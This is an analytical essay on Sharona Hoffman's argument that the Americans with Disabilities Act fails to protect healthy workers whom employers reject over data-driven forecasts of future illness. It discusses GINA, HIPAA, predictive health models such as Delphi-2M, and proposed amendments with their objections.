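# Sharona Hoffman on predicted illness and the Americans with Disabilities Act

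## Whom does the Americans with Disabilities Act protect, and what gap did Hoffman see?

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), the main federal law against disability discrimination, protects people who have a disability, people who used to have one, and people whom an employer believes to have an impairment now. In 2017 the American law professor Sharona Hoffman argued that it does not protect healthy people whom an employer rejects because data suggest they will fall ill later. She argued that modern data analysis makes this gap dangerous, and she urged Congress to amend the Act.

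Hoffman is a professor of law and bioethics at Case Western Reserve University. According to her curriculum vitae (Hoffman, 2026), she worked from 1992 to 1998 as a senior trial attorney at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law. The ADA's employment rules took effect the year she started, and she recalls in a profile, Case Western Reserve University's *Sharona Hoffman, JD*, that every disability case of that period broke new ground. She published a long article on the medical examination of new workers in 2001, sixteen years before her article on big data and the ADA.

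Hoffman has made her argument about predicted illness in several texts and talks. She presented it at a Harvard Law School conference in May 2016. The main text, a law review article titled *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2017), focuses on employers. A companion book chapter, *Big Data's New Discrimination Threats* (2018), extends the argument to lenders, marketers and universities. *The Americans with Disabilities Act and Discrimination Based on Predictive Health Data* (2017), written for a blog symposium on professional football, applies it to athletes. Hoffman lectured on the subject at Boston University in March 2018. That November, her post on the legal blog Balkinization, *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Data* (2018), recast the argument around artificial intelligence. She returned to it in a 2019 article that compares health forecasts with genetic testing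 and in a 2021 chapter with Mariah Dick.

### Impairment and disability

Title I of the ADA covers employment. According to the text the Department of Labor publishes, it has applied since July 1994 to employers with 15 or more employees. It forbids them to discriminate against a qualified person because of a disability. A qualified person can perform the essential functions of the job, with or without a reasonable accommodation. A reasonable accommodation is a change to the job or workplace that lets a person with a disability do the work, and the employer must provide it unless it would cause undue hardship.

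This formula is more complicated than the one in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on race, color, religion, sex and national origin in employment. Everyone has a race and a sex, so anyone can be the victim of discrimination under Title VII. As the employment law scholar Stephen Befort observes in *Let's Try This Again* (2010), disability works differently, as a term of limitation: a person who does not meet the statutory definition has no discrimination claim, however arbitrary the employer's conduct. Most of the litigation over the ADA's reach has therefore turned on the definition. It has three parts, and a person needs to satisfy only one of them:

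- a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity;
- a record of such an impairment;
- being regarded as having such an impairment.

An impairment is a physical or mental disorder or condition, whatever its effect on the person's life. It becomes a disability under the first part of the definition only when it substantially limits a major life activity, such as walking, seeing, breathing or working. Someone with a stiff shoulder who can still do nearly everything has an impairment but not a disability in this sense. The second part protects people with a history of disability, such as a worker who has recovered from a disabling illness and whose employer learns of the illness from an old file.

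Hoffman wants to change the third part of the definition, usually called the "regarded as" provision. Congress took the ADA's whole definition from the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bars disability discrimination in federally funded programs. That act at first covered only people with an actual handicap to employment, but a year later Congress added people with a record of impairment and people whom others regard as impaired. The Supreme Court explained the reason in *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), writing that "society's accumulated myths and fears about disability and disease" can handicap people as much as physical limitations do. Coverage under the "regarded as" provision depends on the employer's beliefs, so a person in perfect health can qualify if the employer wrongly believes that he or she is impaired.

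### What Congress changed in 2008

The "regarded as" provision turned out to be much weaker in court than its supporters had hoped. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff had to show that the employer believed the impairment was *substantially limiting*, not just that it existed. If an employer rejected an applicant because of a slight hand tremor, the applicant would lose unless he could prove that the employer thought the tremor seriously restricted his life. The Court also ruled that judges should take medication and devices into account when deciding whether someone has a disability, which excluded many people whose conditions responded well to treatment.

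In the ADA Amendments Act of 2008, Congress overruled *Sutton* and three other decisions. It kept the three-part definition but changed the rules for interpreting it. Under the new rule, which Befort calls a sweeping reversal, a person meets the "regarded as" test by showing that the employer took a prohibited action because of an actual or perceived impairment. It no longer matters whether the impairment limits a major life activity or whether the employer thought it did. The applicant with the tremor now has to prove only that the tremor was the reason for the employer's action.

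Business and disability groups had negotiated the bill, and Congress attached two limits to the new rule as a compromise. The first excludes impairments that are "transitory and minor." The statute, in the current text on FindLaw, defines a transitory impairment as one with an actual or expected duration of six months or less. An impairment must be both transitory and minor to be excluded. Influenza normally is both, so the provision doesn't cover an employer's reaction to it, but it does cover a reaction to a grave illness that lasts four months. Under the second limit, an employer doesn't have to accommodate a person who qualifies solely under the "regarded as" provision. This would matter little to a healthy person with a poor forecast, since someone without symptoms rarely needs a change to the job.

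In the 2008 amendments, Congress relaxed the test of severity almost entirely, so that even a modest or imaginary impairment is enough, but it left the gap that concerns Hoffman by not addressing timing. The statute still covers people regarded as "having" an impairment, and Hoffman reads the present tense literally, to mean that the employer must believe something is wrong with the person now. She makes the point most directly in the Balkinization post, where she writes that the language "focuses only on employers' perceptions concerning workers' current or past health status." Her conclusion is an inference from the wording, though a natural one, because the statute does not expressly exclude future impairments. Federal courts have since had to rule on the question.

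### When an employer may ask

The ADA also controls how employers obtain medical information, and the rules change as a person moves from applicant to employee. The ADA National Network's *Revisiting Disability-Related-Inquiries and Medical Examinations Under Title I of the ADA* divides the process into three stages.

Before making a job offer, an employer may not conduct a medical examination or ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is. The statute does allow questions about the applicant's ability to perform the job. For example, a warehouse manager can ask whether an applicant is able to lift fifty pounds but cannot ask about back trouble. The rule is meant to make employers judge applicants on their qualifications first.

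The second stage begins with a conditional job offer and ends when the person starts work. During this stage, the employer may require what the statute calls an employment entrance examination. The employer must examine everyone entering the same category of job and keep the results confidential. The examination does not have to relate to the job, and the law places almost no limit on what it covers. *The law of genetic privacy*, a review of the field, describes its permitted scope as "unlimited" and adds that the employer may also have the person sign an authorization for the release of health information.

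The rules become stricter again once the person starts work. An employer may then require an examination or ask about disability only when doing so is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers may also offer voluntary examinations as part of an employee health program.

It is the middle stage that worries Hoffman most among these three. In her 2018 lecture, as reported in Boston University School of Law's *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, she called it a "window of opportunity" for employers, who could learn predictive information from an examination and then rescind the offer. Her Balkinization post gives two examples of what an examiner might look at: the retina, from which software can estimate the risk of heart disease, and patterns of speech, which researchers have used to predict psychosis. (She refers there to "wide-ranging pre-employment examinations,"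 which is accurate only for the period after a conditional offer. Before the offer, the Act forbids medical examinations altogether.)

If such an examination uncovers an existing heart condition and the employer withdraws the offer because of it, the Act applies and the employer will have to defend its decision. Under guidance on the Act reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the employer also may not use the examination to disqualify a person with a disability who can do the essential work now on speculation that the disability will lead to injury later. But if the heart is sound and the examination shows only an elevated risk of disease in fifteen years, on Hoffman's reading the employer may withdraw the offer for that reason alone. The law would then protect workers from speculation about their future health only if they already have a disability.

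Hoffman sees another weakness in the three-stage rules. They govern examinations and inquiries, which the abstract of her article classes as the traditional means of gathering medical data. She contrasts these with newer channels, including social media, workplace wellness programs and data brokers (companies that collect personal information from many sources and sell it). Her term "health-related big data," from a 2017 draft of the companion chapter, covers medical data and any other data from which an analyst can infer a person's health. An employer can buy such data without waiting until it has made a conditional offer.

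### What the genetic discrimination law covers

Congress has already outlawed one kind of discrimination based on health forecasts. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) became law in May 2008, four months before the ADA amendments. Hoffman (2019) traces its history in *What Genetic Testing Teaches About Predictive Health Analytics Regulation*. States began to legislate in the 1970s, at first to protect carriers of the sickle cell trait. In 1991 Wisconsin enacted the first broader statute, which barred employers from requiring genetic tests or penalizing workers who took them, and most other states followed with laws of varying strength. Congress considered bills for thirteen years before it passed one. There was little evidence at the time that employers were discriminating on genetic grounds, and Hoffman cites the legal scholar Jessica Roberts for the view that Congress meant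 to stop the practice before it took hold. GINA is therefore a precedent for legislating against a feared use of predictive data before there is proof that the use is common.

GINA's Title I covers health insurers and its Title II covers employers. Under Title II, an employer may not use genetic information in hiring, firing or other employment decisions, and generally may not request, require or purchase it. Exceptions to the ban on collection include voluntary wellness programs and the monitoring of workers exposed to toxic substances. The ban also narrows the ADA's middle stage, because employers may not use the otherwise broad entrance examination to collect genetic information.

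GINA defines genetic information as a person's own genetic tests, the genetic tests of family members, and the appearance of a disease or disorder in family members. The last item makes an ordinary family medical history protected information. But all three concern heredity, and GINA does not cover a forecast from any other source, even if it concerns the same disease and is just as accurate. If two healthy applicants have the same elevated risk of heart disease, an employer violates GINA by rejecting one over a risk inferred from a parent's heart attack, but not by rejecting the other over a risk inferred from a retinal photograph or purchase records.

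Congress drew this boundary because it was responding to the spread of genetic testing. Critics have found the statute narrow in other respects too. It does not apply to life or disability insurers. Hoffman notes that it probably does not cover biological information such as the microbiome (the community of microbes in the body) or epigenetic markers (chemical changes that affect how genes work). It also does not help people who already have symptoms of a genetic disease, though many of them can turn to the ADA.

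### The person whom neither law protects

Hoffman's football post gives an example of someone whom neither statute protects. A National Football League club analyzes data on its players from drills, medical examinations and wearable sensors, concludes that a fully fit player is likely to develop back or shoulder trouble, and terminates his contract. The ADA does not protect him because he has no impairment that limits a major life activity and no record of one, and the club does not regard him as having an impairment, since it knows he is healthy now. GINA does not protect him either, because the forecast came from data about his movements, not about his genes or his relatives.

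He would be better protected if the club had misread a scan and dismissed him in the false belief that his back was already damaged. He could then sue under the "regarded as" provision, even though he is healthy. On Hoffman's reading, that provision does not protect him because the club dismissed him for an injury it only predicted.

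## How could an employer predict a worker's future illness, and is there evidence that employers do?

The football club in Hoffman's example can measure its players every day. Most employers know much less about the people they hire, and the ADA forbids them to ask about disability before they make an offer. But they have a financial reason to want to know more. In her companion chapter, Hoffman argues that employers want to avoid absences, low productivity and, most of all, high health care costs. Employer-sponsored insurance covers almost 157 million people under 65, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. Annual premiums for family coverage had reached $26,993 in KFF's *2025 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025).

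### Where the data would come from

Social media is the easiest source of health information for employers to reach. Hoffman's chapter cites a 2016 survey by the job site CareerBuilder of more than 2,000 hiring managers, in which 60 percent of employers acknowledged reading candidates' social networking pages. Hoffman (2017), in *Our laws don't do enough to protect our health data*, suggests they might learn there that someone smokes, hates exercise or has high cholesterol. In her example of an employer acting on such material, a company dismissed a man for abusing medical leave after it found vacation photographs he had posted while off work following shoulder surgery. This example is less apt because the company was reacting to his conduct, not predicting his health.

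Workplace wellness programs collect health data more systematically. They reward workers for exercising, giving up smoking or attending screenings, and they routinely ask workers about their health. According to KFF's *Health Screening and Health Promotion and Wellness Programs*, 79 percent of large firms offering health benefits had at least one such program in 2024, 56 percent offered a questionnaire on matters such as lifestyle and stress, and 44 percent offered an examination by a medical professional. Fewer firms use wearable devices. KFF's *2023 Employer Health Benefits Survey* found that 10 percent of firms with 50 or more workers and health benefits collected data from workers' apps or devices for these programs, about the same share as in 2019. Outside vendors run many of the programs and promise confidentiality, but Hoffman notes that they do not always provide it. Since most participants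 are already employees, the data would be more useful for deciding whom to promote or dismiss than whom to hire.

Data brokers can also supply information on applicants, which they compile from social media posts, census and property records, state hospital records, insurance claims and retail purchases. Hoffman writes in her chapter that brokers sell lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, AIDS and depression. In her Boston lecture, she said she had met an employee of the broker Acxiom who told her that data about individuals and their diseases could be sold. The ADA already covers someone whom an employer rejects for an illness on such a list. The gap in the ADA's coverage concerns predictions of future illness, which an analyst could make from the brokers' other data, such as purchases and habits.

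Public health databases contain no names, but Hoffman thinks employers could use them to build profiles of people to avoid. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lets anyone look up cancer rates by age, sex, race, ethnicity and region. She imagines an employer who learns that certain cancers are most common among women over 50 of a particular ethnicity and stops hiring such women. Her example illustrates the gap in the law poorly, because federal law already forbids employers to reject applicants because of their sex, ethnicity or age (if they are 40 or older), whatever the employer's motive.

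### Why the health privacy rule misses most of it

The federal medical privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), does little to restrict this market. It applies only to health care providers, health insurers, clearinghouses that process health data, and their business associates. Hoffman concludes that it does not cover social media companies, data miners or wellness vendors. That conclusion is too broad, because a wellness vendor that handles data for an employer's health plan may count as a business associate.

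The rule also protects only information that identifies a person. A hospital may share records after removing 18 kinds of identifier, but an expert can sometimes work out whose they are. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, now a Harvard professor, found the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by matching anonymized records of state employees with the voter rolls of Cambridge. Hoffman said in her lecture that sex, zip code and birthdate are enough to identify at least 80 percent of people in some areas. Records that meet the HIPAA standard are harder to match, because the hospital must remove full birthdates and full zip codes.

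Finally, HIPAA protects only health information, and much of the data used to predict illness is not health information. A receipt from a bicycle shop, for example, contains no medical facts, so HIPAA would not cover it even if the law bound every data broker in the country. In *Emergent Medical Data*, the legal scholar Mason Marks (2021) points out that software can infer health from behavior with no apparent connection to it, and calls the product of such inferences "emergent medical data."

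### From a pattern in a group to a forecast for one person

To forecast illness, an analyst starts with records of many people's earlier circumstances and later health. The analyst uses a statistical model to find which circumstances tended to precede a disease, then enters a new person's details to estimate their probability of developing it. An employer would still have to choose the level of risk at which it turns someone away.

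Medical research strongly supports some of Hoffman's examples of predictive facts, but others are much weaker. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, stroke and several cancers, and women who have never given birth, or who had their first child after 30, have a higher risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her example of a biomarker (a molecule in the body that indicates a condition) comes from a 2014 study in which people with low levels of ten fats in the blood were more likely to already have cognitive impairment or to develop it within a few years, so the test partly detected an existing condition.

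Her more striking examples, about shopping, voting and credit, have much weaker support. All come from a February 2016 Wall Street Journal article that relied on people in the business. DataEthics' *Companies Analyse Big Data To Predict Who Will Get Sick* repeats the comparison of a healthy bike shop customer with someone who spends money on video games. Pixel Envy's *Health and Privacy at Work* reproduces passages in which an executive of the wellness firm Welltok says that midterm voters tend to be healthier than non-voters, and a health consultant at Deloitte says that credit scores can suggest whether a patient will return to the hospital after an illness. The claim about credit scores concerns people who have already been ill, but Hoffman's chapter generalizes it to say that people with low credit scores are in poorer health.

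Even a real difference between groups may reveal little about one member. Midterm voters may be healthier on average partly because sick people stay home, but many people who never vote are in excellent health. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people apply for jobs and 5 percent of them will develop a certain disease. A model flags 80 percent of those who will develop it and 10 percent of those who won't.

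| | Will fall ill | Will stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flags 135 people, and 95 of them, or 70 percent, would have stayed well. People who would stay well far outnumber those who would fall ill, so a small error rate in the first group produces more flags than a high success rate in the second. The share of wrong flags grows as the disease becomes rarer. If only 1 percent of the applicants were going to fall ill, the same model would flag 107 people and be wrong about 99 of them.

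These errors might not deter an employer. In the example, a flagged applicant has a 30 percent chance of falling ill, compared with about 1 percent for an unflagged one. By rejecting all 135 flagged applicants, the employer avoids 40 of the 50 future cases. If it has plenty of other qualified applicants, it loses little by wrongly rejecting the other 95, but they lose a chance at the job.

The example also assumes accurate data. In her Balkinization post, Hoffman points out that electronic health records are full of errors. Hospitals often design them to record charges, so a diagnosis code may reflect what an insurer reimburses. A model trained on unreliable records reproduces their errors when it assesses people.

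### What current models can predict

Hoffman's examples were mostly models that predict one disease or a handful. Researchers have since built models that forecast hundreds of diseases at once. The best documented is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next fragment of a text, and trained the adapted model on the records of 402,799 members of UK Biobank, a large British health study. Delphi-2M uses a person's past diagnoses, age at each diagnosis, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking to estimate the rate at which each of more than 1,000 diseases will follow.

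The team measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that, of two people of the same sex and similar age, only one of whom will get a disease, the model gives the higher risk to the one who will get it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. When the researchers applied it unchanged to 1.93 million Danes, it averaged 0.67. It roughly matched the risk scores that doctors use for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single routine blood test.

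Another test is closer to what an employer would want to know. The researchers gave the model the medical histories of more than 63,000 people up to the age of 60 and had it simulate each person's later diagnoses. In the first year, 17 percent of the simulated diagnoses were correct, and after twenty years fewer than 14 percent were. Forecasts from age and sex alone were right 12 to 13 percent of the time. After twenty years, then, a full medical history added very little to age and sex, which an employer can usually guess from a job interview. Shmatko and colleagues write that predictions for individuals are "strongly influenced by statistical chance."

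They also found the kind of data problem Hoffman described. UK Biobank combines hospital records, general practitioners' records and patients' own reports, and some participants lack one or more of these. These gaps affected Delphi-2M's predictions. Its predicted rate of septicemia (blood poisoning) was eight times higher for people with any other hospital record than for people without one, partly because hospitals make nearly all septicemia diagnoses. An employer using such a score could penalize an applicant because of how the database was assembled.

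Newer models use more data. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on forecasting for intensive-care patients, lists one model that adapts Delphi's design to data from 1.7 million patients of the Mass General Brigham hospitals, and another, CoMET, trained on data from 118 million patients in 310 health systems. HealthFormer, the subject of *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), uses more detailed data on fewer people. Its training data covered over 15,000 volunteers and 667 kinds of measurement, from blood tests to gut microbes. It improved prediction for 27 of 30 outcomes (diseases and death) and beat established clinical risk scores in every comparison.

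A model can be good at ranking and still fail to predict what will happen to someone. *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026), which presents a rival to Delphi, attributes Delphi's poor results on next-disease prediction mainly to F1 scores of zero, which mean that the model never correctly identified the disease in question. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, adds that simulated health histories can look plausible without being clinically valid.

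An employer would rarely have a worker's complete medical history, except perhaps after a conditional offer, when it may ask a new hire to authorize the release of records. Two recent models don't need that history. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained SleepFM on sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. It predicted 130 conditions from one night in a sleep laboratory with a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index resembles the AUC, but measures how well a model ranks people by how soon they fall ill. For death from any cause, SleepFM scored 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a model that used only age, sex, body mass and ethnicity. But few employers could demand a night of brain and heart recordings.

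Wrist movement is far easier to collect. Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, trained a model called Sensori on recordings from 91,037 people in Britain and China. They evaluated it on another 31,603 people, including some in the United States, but tested its disease forecasts only on British participants. Adding wrist data to basic facts such as age, weight and smoking significantly improved six-year forecasts for 26 of 87 conditions, with a median gain of 0.064 in the C-index. The gain was largest for Parkinson's disease, at 0.172, and was also large for depression and alcohol problems. Sensori uses the raw signal from a research device, so an employer that received only step counts and hours of sleep could not reproduce these results.

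Wang and colleagues caution that their model may be detecting early disease that doctors have not yet diagnosed. SleepFM may be doing the same, since Thapa and colleagues counted any diagnosis first recorded more than seven days after the sleep study as a future one. The existing Act would apply if an employer took a poor score as a sign that Parkinson's disease had already begun, rather than as a prediction that it would develop.

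### What employers have done with predictions

Hoffman's main example is Walmart. The Wall Street Journal article reported that Walmart and other companies were paying firms such as Castlight to analyze data on their workers. According to the extract carried by Fox News, the purpose was to find workers at risk of diabetes, for example, and send them messages recommending a doctor or a weight-loss program. Companies said they wanted healthier workers and lower bills, and employees could generally decline to take part. According to *How companies are forecasting health needs with employee data*, in Becker's Hospital Review, someone considering spinal surgery might receive a suggestion to seek a second opinion or try physical therapy.

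Castlight also predicted pregnancies. According to an extract in Seenthis' *Bosses Harness Big Data to Predict Which Workers Might Get Sick*, its software searched insurance claims for women who had stopped filling birth-control prescriptions, and Castlight's health app for searches about fertility. It combined the results with each woman's age and the ages of any children, then sent likely candidates advice on prenatal care. Some competitors, including Welltok, also bought consumer data from brokers.

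A Castlight manager told the journalist Valentina Zarya that the company could identify the workers it flagged but gave employers only totals, and never for a group of fewer than 40. *Employers Are Quietly Using Big Data to Track Employee Pregnancies* (Zarya, 2016) also quotes two law professors who doubted that these safeguards were enough. Nicolas Terry of Indiana University said, "You might as well put employees' pictures on a bulletin board." James Hodge of Arizona State University suggested that an employer who learned that twice as many women as expected might become pregnant could decide to hire fewer women. His scenario was hypothetical, and such a policy would be sex discrimination under existing law. The Castlight case shows that large employers were paying for health predictions by 2016, but Hoffman's claim that it "takes little imagination" to see discriminatory uses is conjecture.

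Hoffman has firmer evidence on smoking and obesity. Citing the legal scholar Jessica Roberts, she writes that some employers already reject applicants who smoke or are obese because they anticipate health problems. This is the closest documented practice to the one she fears, since a smoker may be healthy when applying for the job. But an employer can see that an applicant is obese and can ask whether he smokes, without using a data broker or an algorithm. The practice therefore shows a motive for discrimination, but not that employers use big data to carry it out.

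More recent evidence concerns monitoring at work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, collected comments from workers, employers and researchers for *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024). Twenty-seven commenters said that employers may require workers to wear devices, some of which record heart rate and blood pressure. They said such devices are used in warehouses, heavy industry, health care and offices. Ten of the 11 stakeholders GAO interviewed for *Digital Surveillance* (2025) said that digital surveillance tools can alert workers to possible health problems. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers GAO too negative. Its *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025) emphasizes that four commenters, including a union, had described employers using surveillance to prevent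 or reduce illness.

According to the trade publication MeriTalk, GAO's 2025 study links surveillance to poor evaluations, lower pay, discipline and dismissal, and finds that women, people with disabilities and communities of color are harmed more. These harms come from monitoring how people work now, and GAO does not attribute them to predictions of disease.

No evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows an employer rejecting or dismissing a healthy worker because an algorithm predicted illness, and Hoffman's texts contain no such case. This is weaker evidence that employers don't do it than it seems, because employers seldom explain rejections, and an applicant turned away over a purchased risk score would probably never find out. If Hoffman is right that the practice is legal, a worker who did find out would have little reason to sue, and lawsuits are how discrimination usually becomes public.

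There are also reasons to think the practice may really be rare. The most capable models require data that few employers hold, and they improve less on predictions from age and sex the further ahead they forecast. An employer also gains from avoiding a worker's future illness only if the worker would still have been on its health plan when the illness came, so a forecast of heart disease in fifteen years is worth little to a company whose staff usually leave after five. The incentive is stronger for expensive conditions that are likely to appear within a few years. These include Parkinson's disease and depression, for which wrist data improved six-year forecasts most.

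## What would Hoffman change in the Act, and do the objections hold?

Hoffman proposes that the ADA forbid employers to act on predictions of future illness and require them to disclose in writing when they gather health data other than through a medical examination or a direct inquiry. She does not want to ban big data altogether. In her companion chapter, she proposes both changes for the whole Act, including the titles on public services and on private businesses such as banks. She also suggests that other anti-discrimination laws could follow the same model.

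### The ban on acting on forecasts

The Act's "regarded as" provision now covers a person whom an employer regards as having an impairment. In her Balkinization post, Hoffman would ban discrimination based on predicted illness by adding "or as likely to develop a physical or mental impairment in the future." A plaintiff would have to prove that the employer acted out of worry about such an impairment. As in other "regarded as" cases, the plaintiff would not have to show that the employer expected a condition severe enough to be a disability.

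Hoffman would require the feared impairment to be "non-transitory," so an employer's worry about next winter's influenza would not count. Taken literally, this wording excludes more than the present law, which excludes an impairment only if it is both transitory and minor. Hoffman's rule would not cover a predicted illness that would be grave but last four months. She probably meant the word as shorthand, since she gives the full phrase when she describes the existing law.

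The word "likely" is a more serious problem. In the example of 1,000 applicants, those the model flagged had a 30 percent chance of falling ill, so an employer that rejected them all could truthfully say it thought each would probably stay well. A court might read "likely" generously, but it might not. Elsewhere in the chapter, Hoffman describes the people she wants to protect as those thought to be "at risk of impairment in later years," and that phrase would suit the statute better.

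Her football player shows how much the amendment would add. Suppose that a club drops a fit player over his back:

- If the club believes that his back is damaged now, the ADA already protects him, whether or not the club is right. The amendment changes nothing.
- If the club relies on a genetic test that shows a susceptibility to back disease, GINA already protects him. The amendment would give him a second claim, under the ADA.
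- If the club relies on sensor and sleep data, neither law protects him on Hoffman's reading. The amendment would give him his only claim under the two statutes.

A football player would still have trouble winning a case under Hoffman's amendment, because it would protect him only from the club's reaction to his vulnerability. In her football post, Hoffman lists devices that record heart rate, sleep, body temperature, hydration, head impacts, speed and acceleration, and writes that the data can identify players who are slower, weaker or vulnerable to injury. A club that wanted to hide its real reason could point to the player's speed, using figures from the same sensors.

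### Written notice

Hoffman doubts that the ban would work alone. People may never discover that an employer mined data about them or paid a broker to do it, and so would have no evidence for a lawsuit. She would therefore revise the section of Title I on medical examinations to require employers to tell applicants and employees in writing if they intend to obtain health-related data by nontraditional means. She would add similar duties to the titles on public services and private businesses.

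She is right about the problem, but the notice she describes would solve only part of it. A worker would learn from it that the employer intended to collect data, but not what the employer concluded. The football player, who already knows that he wears a sensor, needs to know that an analyst used his sleep records to forecast back trouble and that the people who decided on his contract saw the forecast.

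The notice might also go to almost everyone. Hoffman's idea of health-related data is so broad that an employer might have to send one just for glancing at applicants' social media pages. Cautious employers would probably put a standard paragraph in every application form, and applicants would stop reading it. Even so, a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the paragraph to demand the employer's records. If Congress penalized employers for failing to give notice, the lawyer could also prove that violation without proving why the employer rejected anyone.

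### A law for everyone

Hoffman expects opponents to object that the amendment would extend the ADA to all Americans, since even the healthiest person may show signs of some future frailty. On a traditional view, anti-discrimination laws exist to protect particular vulnerable groups, known in law as "discrete and insular" minorities.

She answers that most federal employment discrimination laws already protect everybody. Title VII covers men and white people, the Equal Pay Act covers both sexes, and GINA covers everyone, including healthy people. She finds that only the age discrimination statute explicitly limits its protected class, to people aged 40 and over. The ADA's existing "regarded as" provision also covers any healthy person whom an employer wrongly believes to be impaired.

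This answer to the objection is convincing, because the number of people who could sue doesn't determine how much conduct the law forbids. Everyone has a race, yet Title VII restricts an employer only when race affects its decisions. Similarly, an employer that made no guesses about its workers' future health would never violate Hoffman's ban.

Hoffman also uses the comparison with GINA to argue that it makes little sense to outlaw genetic discrimination but not discrimination by algorithm. This second use is weaker, because Congress had a special reason to protect genetic information. The legal scholars Areheart and Roberts explain in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* (2019) that Congress wanted to relieve anxieties that could discourage people from taking genetic tests. Few people will change what they buy or stop voting because an employer might analyze those records.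 But people might refuse sleep studies, retinal photographs and wellness screenings if they could lose a job over the results, so Congress's reason does apply to those.

### More lawsuits

Hoffman also answers the fear that her proposals would "open the floodgates of litigation." In the chapter, she writes that a plaintiff would have to show three things:

1. The employer engaged in data mining or sought information from data brokers.
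2. It discovered information that predicted health.
3. It based an adverse decision on that information.

She concedes that many plaintiffs would find this extremely difficult or impossible, and she infers that lawyers would not pursue weak cases.

But her amendment does not contain all of these requirements. It covers anyone whom an employer regards as likely to develop an impairment, however the employer formed that view. If an interviewer sees that an applicant is obese and rejects him for fear of diabetes, the applicant would have a claim even though the employer mined no data and paid no broker. Refusals to hire smokers and obese people are the best documented practice of this kind, so the amendment could produce more lawsuits than Hoffman's list suggests. If Congress wrote the list into the statute to prevent that, these applicants would have no protection.

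Her concession also raises a doubt about the ban's value, because a ban that few people can enforce depends on employers' willingness to obey it. Hoffman accepts this, and said in her Boston lecture that most employers want to do the right thing and will, she hopes, refrain from discrimination once they have guidance. That is plausible for a large company with lawyers on its staff, which would hesitate to buy a product openly sold for an illegal purpose, but less so for an employer that makes an informal guess and leaves no record.

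In *Anticipating Disability* (2026), Alice Abrokwa, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives other reasons not to expect a flood of lawsuits. She thinks the present statute, properly read, already covers predicted disabilities, but she points out that a covered worker must still present the basic elements of discrimination. If the employer then offers a legitimate reason, the worker must show that it is a pretext. She also expects and hopes that employers will rarely discriminate based on forecasts. She notes that California and Australia have broader definitions of disability and have not had the overload that critics predict, though she gives no figures for either.

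Hoffman considers wrongful exclusion a more pressing problem than unfounded claims. She cites a study by Befort of how often courts gave employers summary judgment (victory without a trial) on the ground that the plaintiff was not disabled. The rate was 74.4 percent before the 2008 amendments and 45.9 percent afterwards. In a later study, the legal scholar Nicole Buonocore Porter classed as wrong 18 percent of the federal decisions on the definition of disability between 2019 and 2023. These figures concern people who said they had disabilities, so they do not show how many healthy workers would sue over forecasts of illness. But they suggest that many such workers would lose early if Congress left the wording unclear.

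### Risks that people choose

Some things that predict illness are choices, and an employer may think it unfair to bear their cost. According to Boston University's report of her lecture, Hoffman thought employers could make exceptions for people who knowingly take risks, such as smokers and people who do extreme sports.

The exception doesn't fit Hoffman's rule. The phrase she would add to the ADA doesn't distinguish between chosen and unchosen risks, and she says in her chapter that the law should cover predictions drawn from people's habits and purchases. She calls smoking the "most obvious example" of a behavior that predicts disease. If employers could still reject smokers because they expected them to fall ill, the amendment would permit part of the only practice she can document.

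It would also be hard to decide which risks count as voluntary. Diet, exercise and the age at which a woman has her first child all involve some choice, and Hoffman's texts list all three as predictors of disease. The football player chose to take up a dangerous sport, so on a broad reading of the exception, the club could drop him because of the risk he takes by playing for it.

Existing law offers little support for such a line. Title VII protects religion, which people can change. The ADA generally does not ask how someone acquired an impairment, so a smoker who already has lung cancer can claim its protection. Under Hoffman's exception, an employer could reject the same person while he was still healthy, because it expected him to get cancer. Areheart and Roberts note that some states already forbid employers to penalize workers for lawful conduct away from work. Hoffman would do better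 to drop the exception. An employer could still object to smoking for reasons unrelated to future illness, such as long breaks.

### Rothstein and the duty to accommodate

The legal scholar Mark Rothstein is concerned with what accommodations a protected person could demand. Hoffman would cover people who are predicted to become ill under the "regarded as" provision, which carries no right to reasonable accommodation. Yet a worker who can do the job without an accommodation may still need one to stay healthy. The football player might ask for fewer full-contact practices to protect his back. Under Hoffman's amendment, the club could not drop him because of the forecast, but it could refuse his request.

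Rothstein (2020), in *Predictive Health Information and Employment Discrimination under the ADA and GINA*, describes an alternative he first published in 1997. He would add a fourth part to the definition of disability to cover "having a risk of a future physical or mental impairment" that would substantially limit a major life activity, having a record of such a risk, or being regarded as having one. Because this part would be separate from the existing "regarded as" provision, Rothstein believes it would include a right to accommodation.

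His version avoids the problem with the word "likely," since a 30 percent chance is a risk. But it is narrower than Hoffman's in another respect, because the future impairment would have to be substantially limiting, a test that Congress removed from the "regarded as" provision in 2008. A player predicted to develop severe back disease would probably qualify. A player whose shoulder was expected to end his career but leave him able to do nearly everything else might not, although Hoffman's amendment would cover him.

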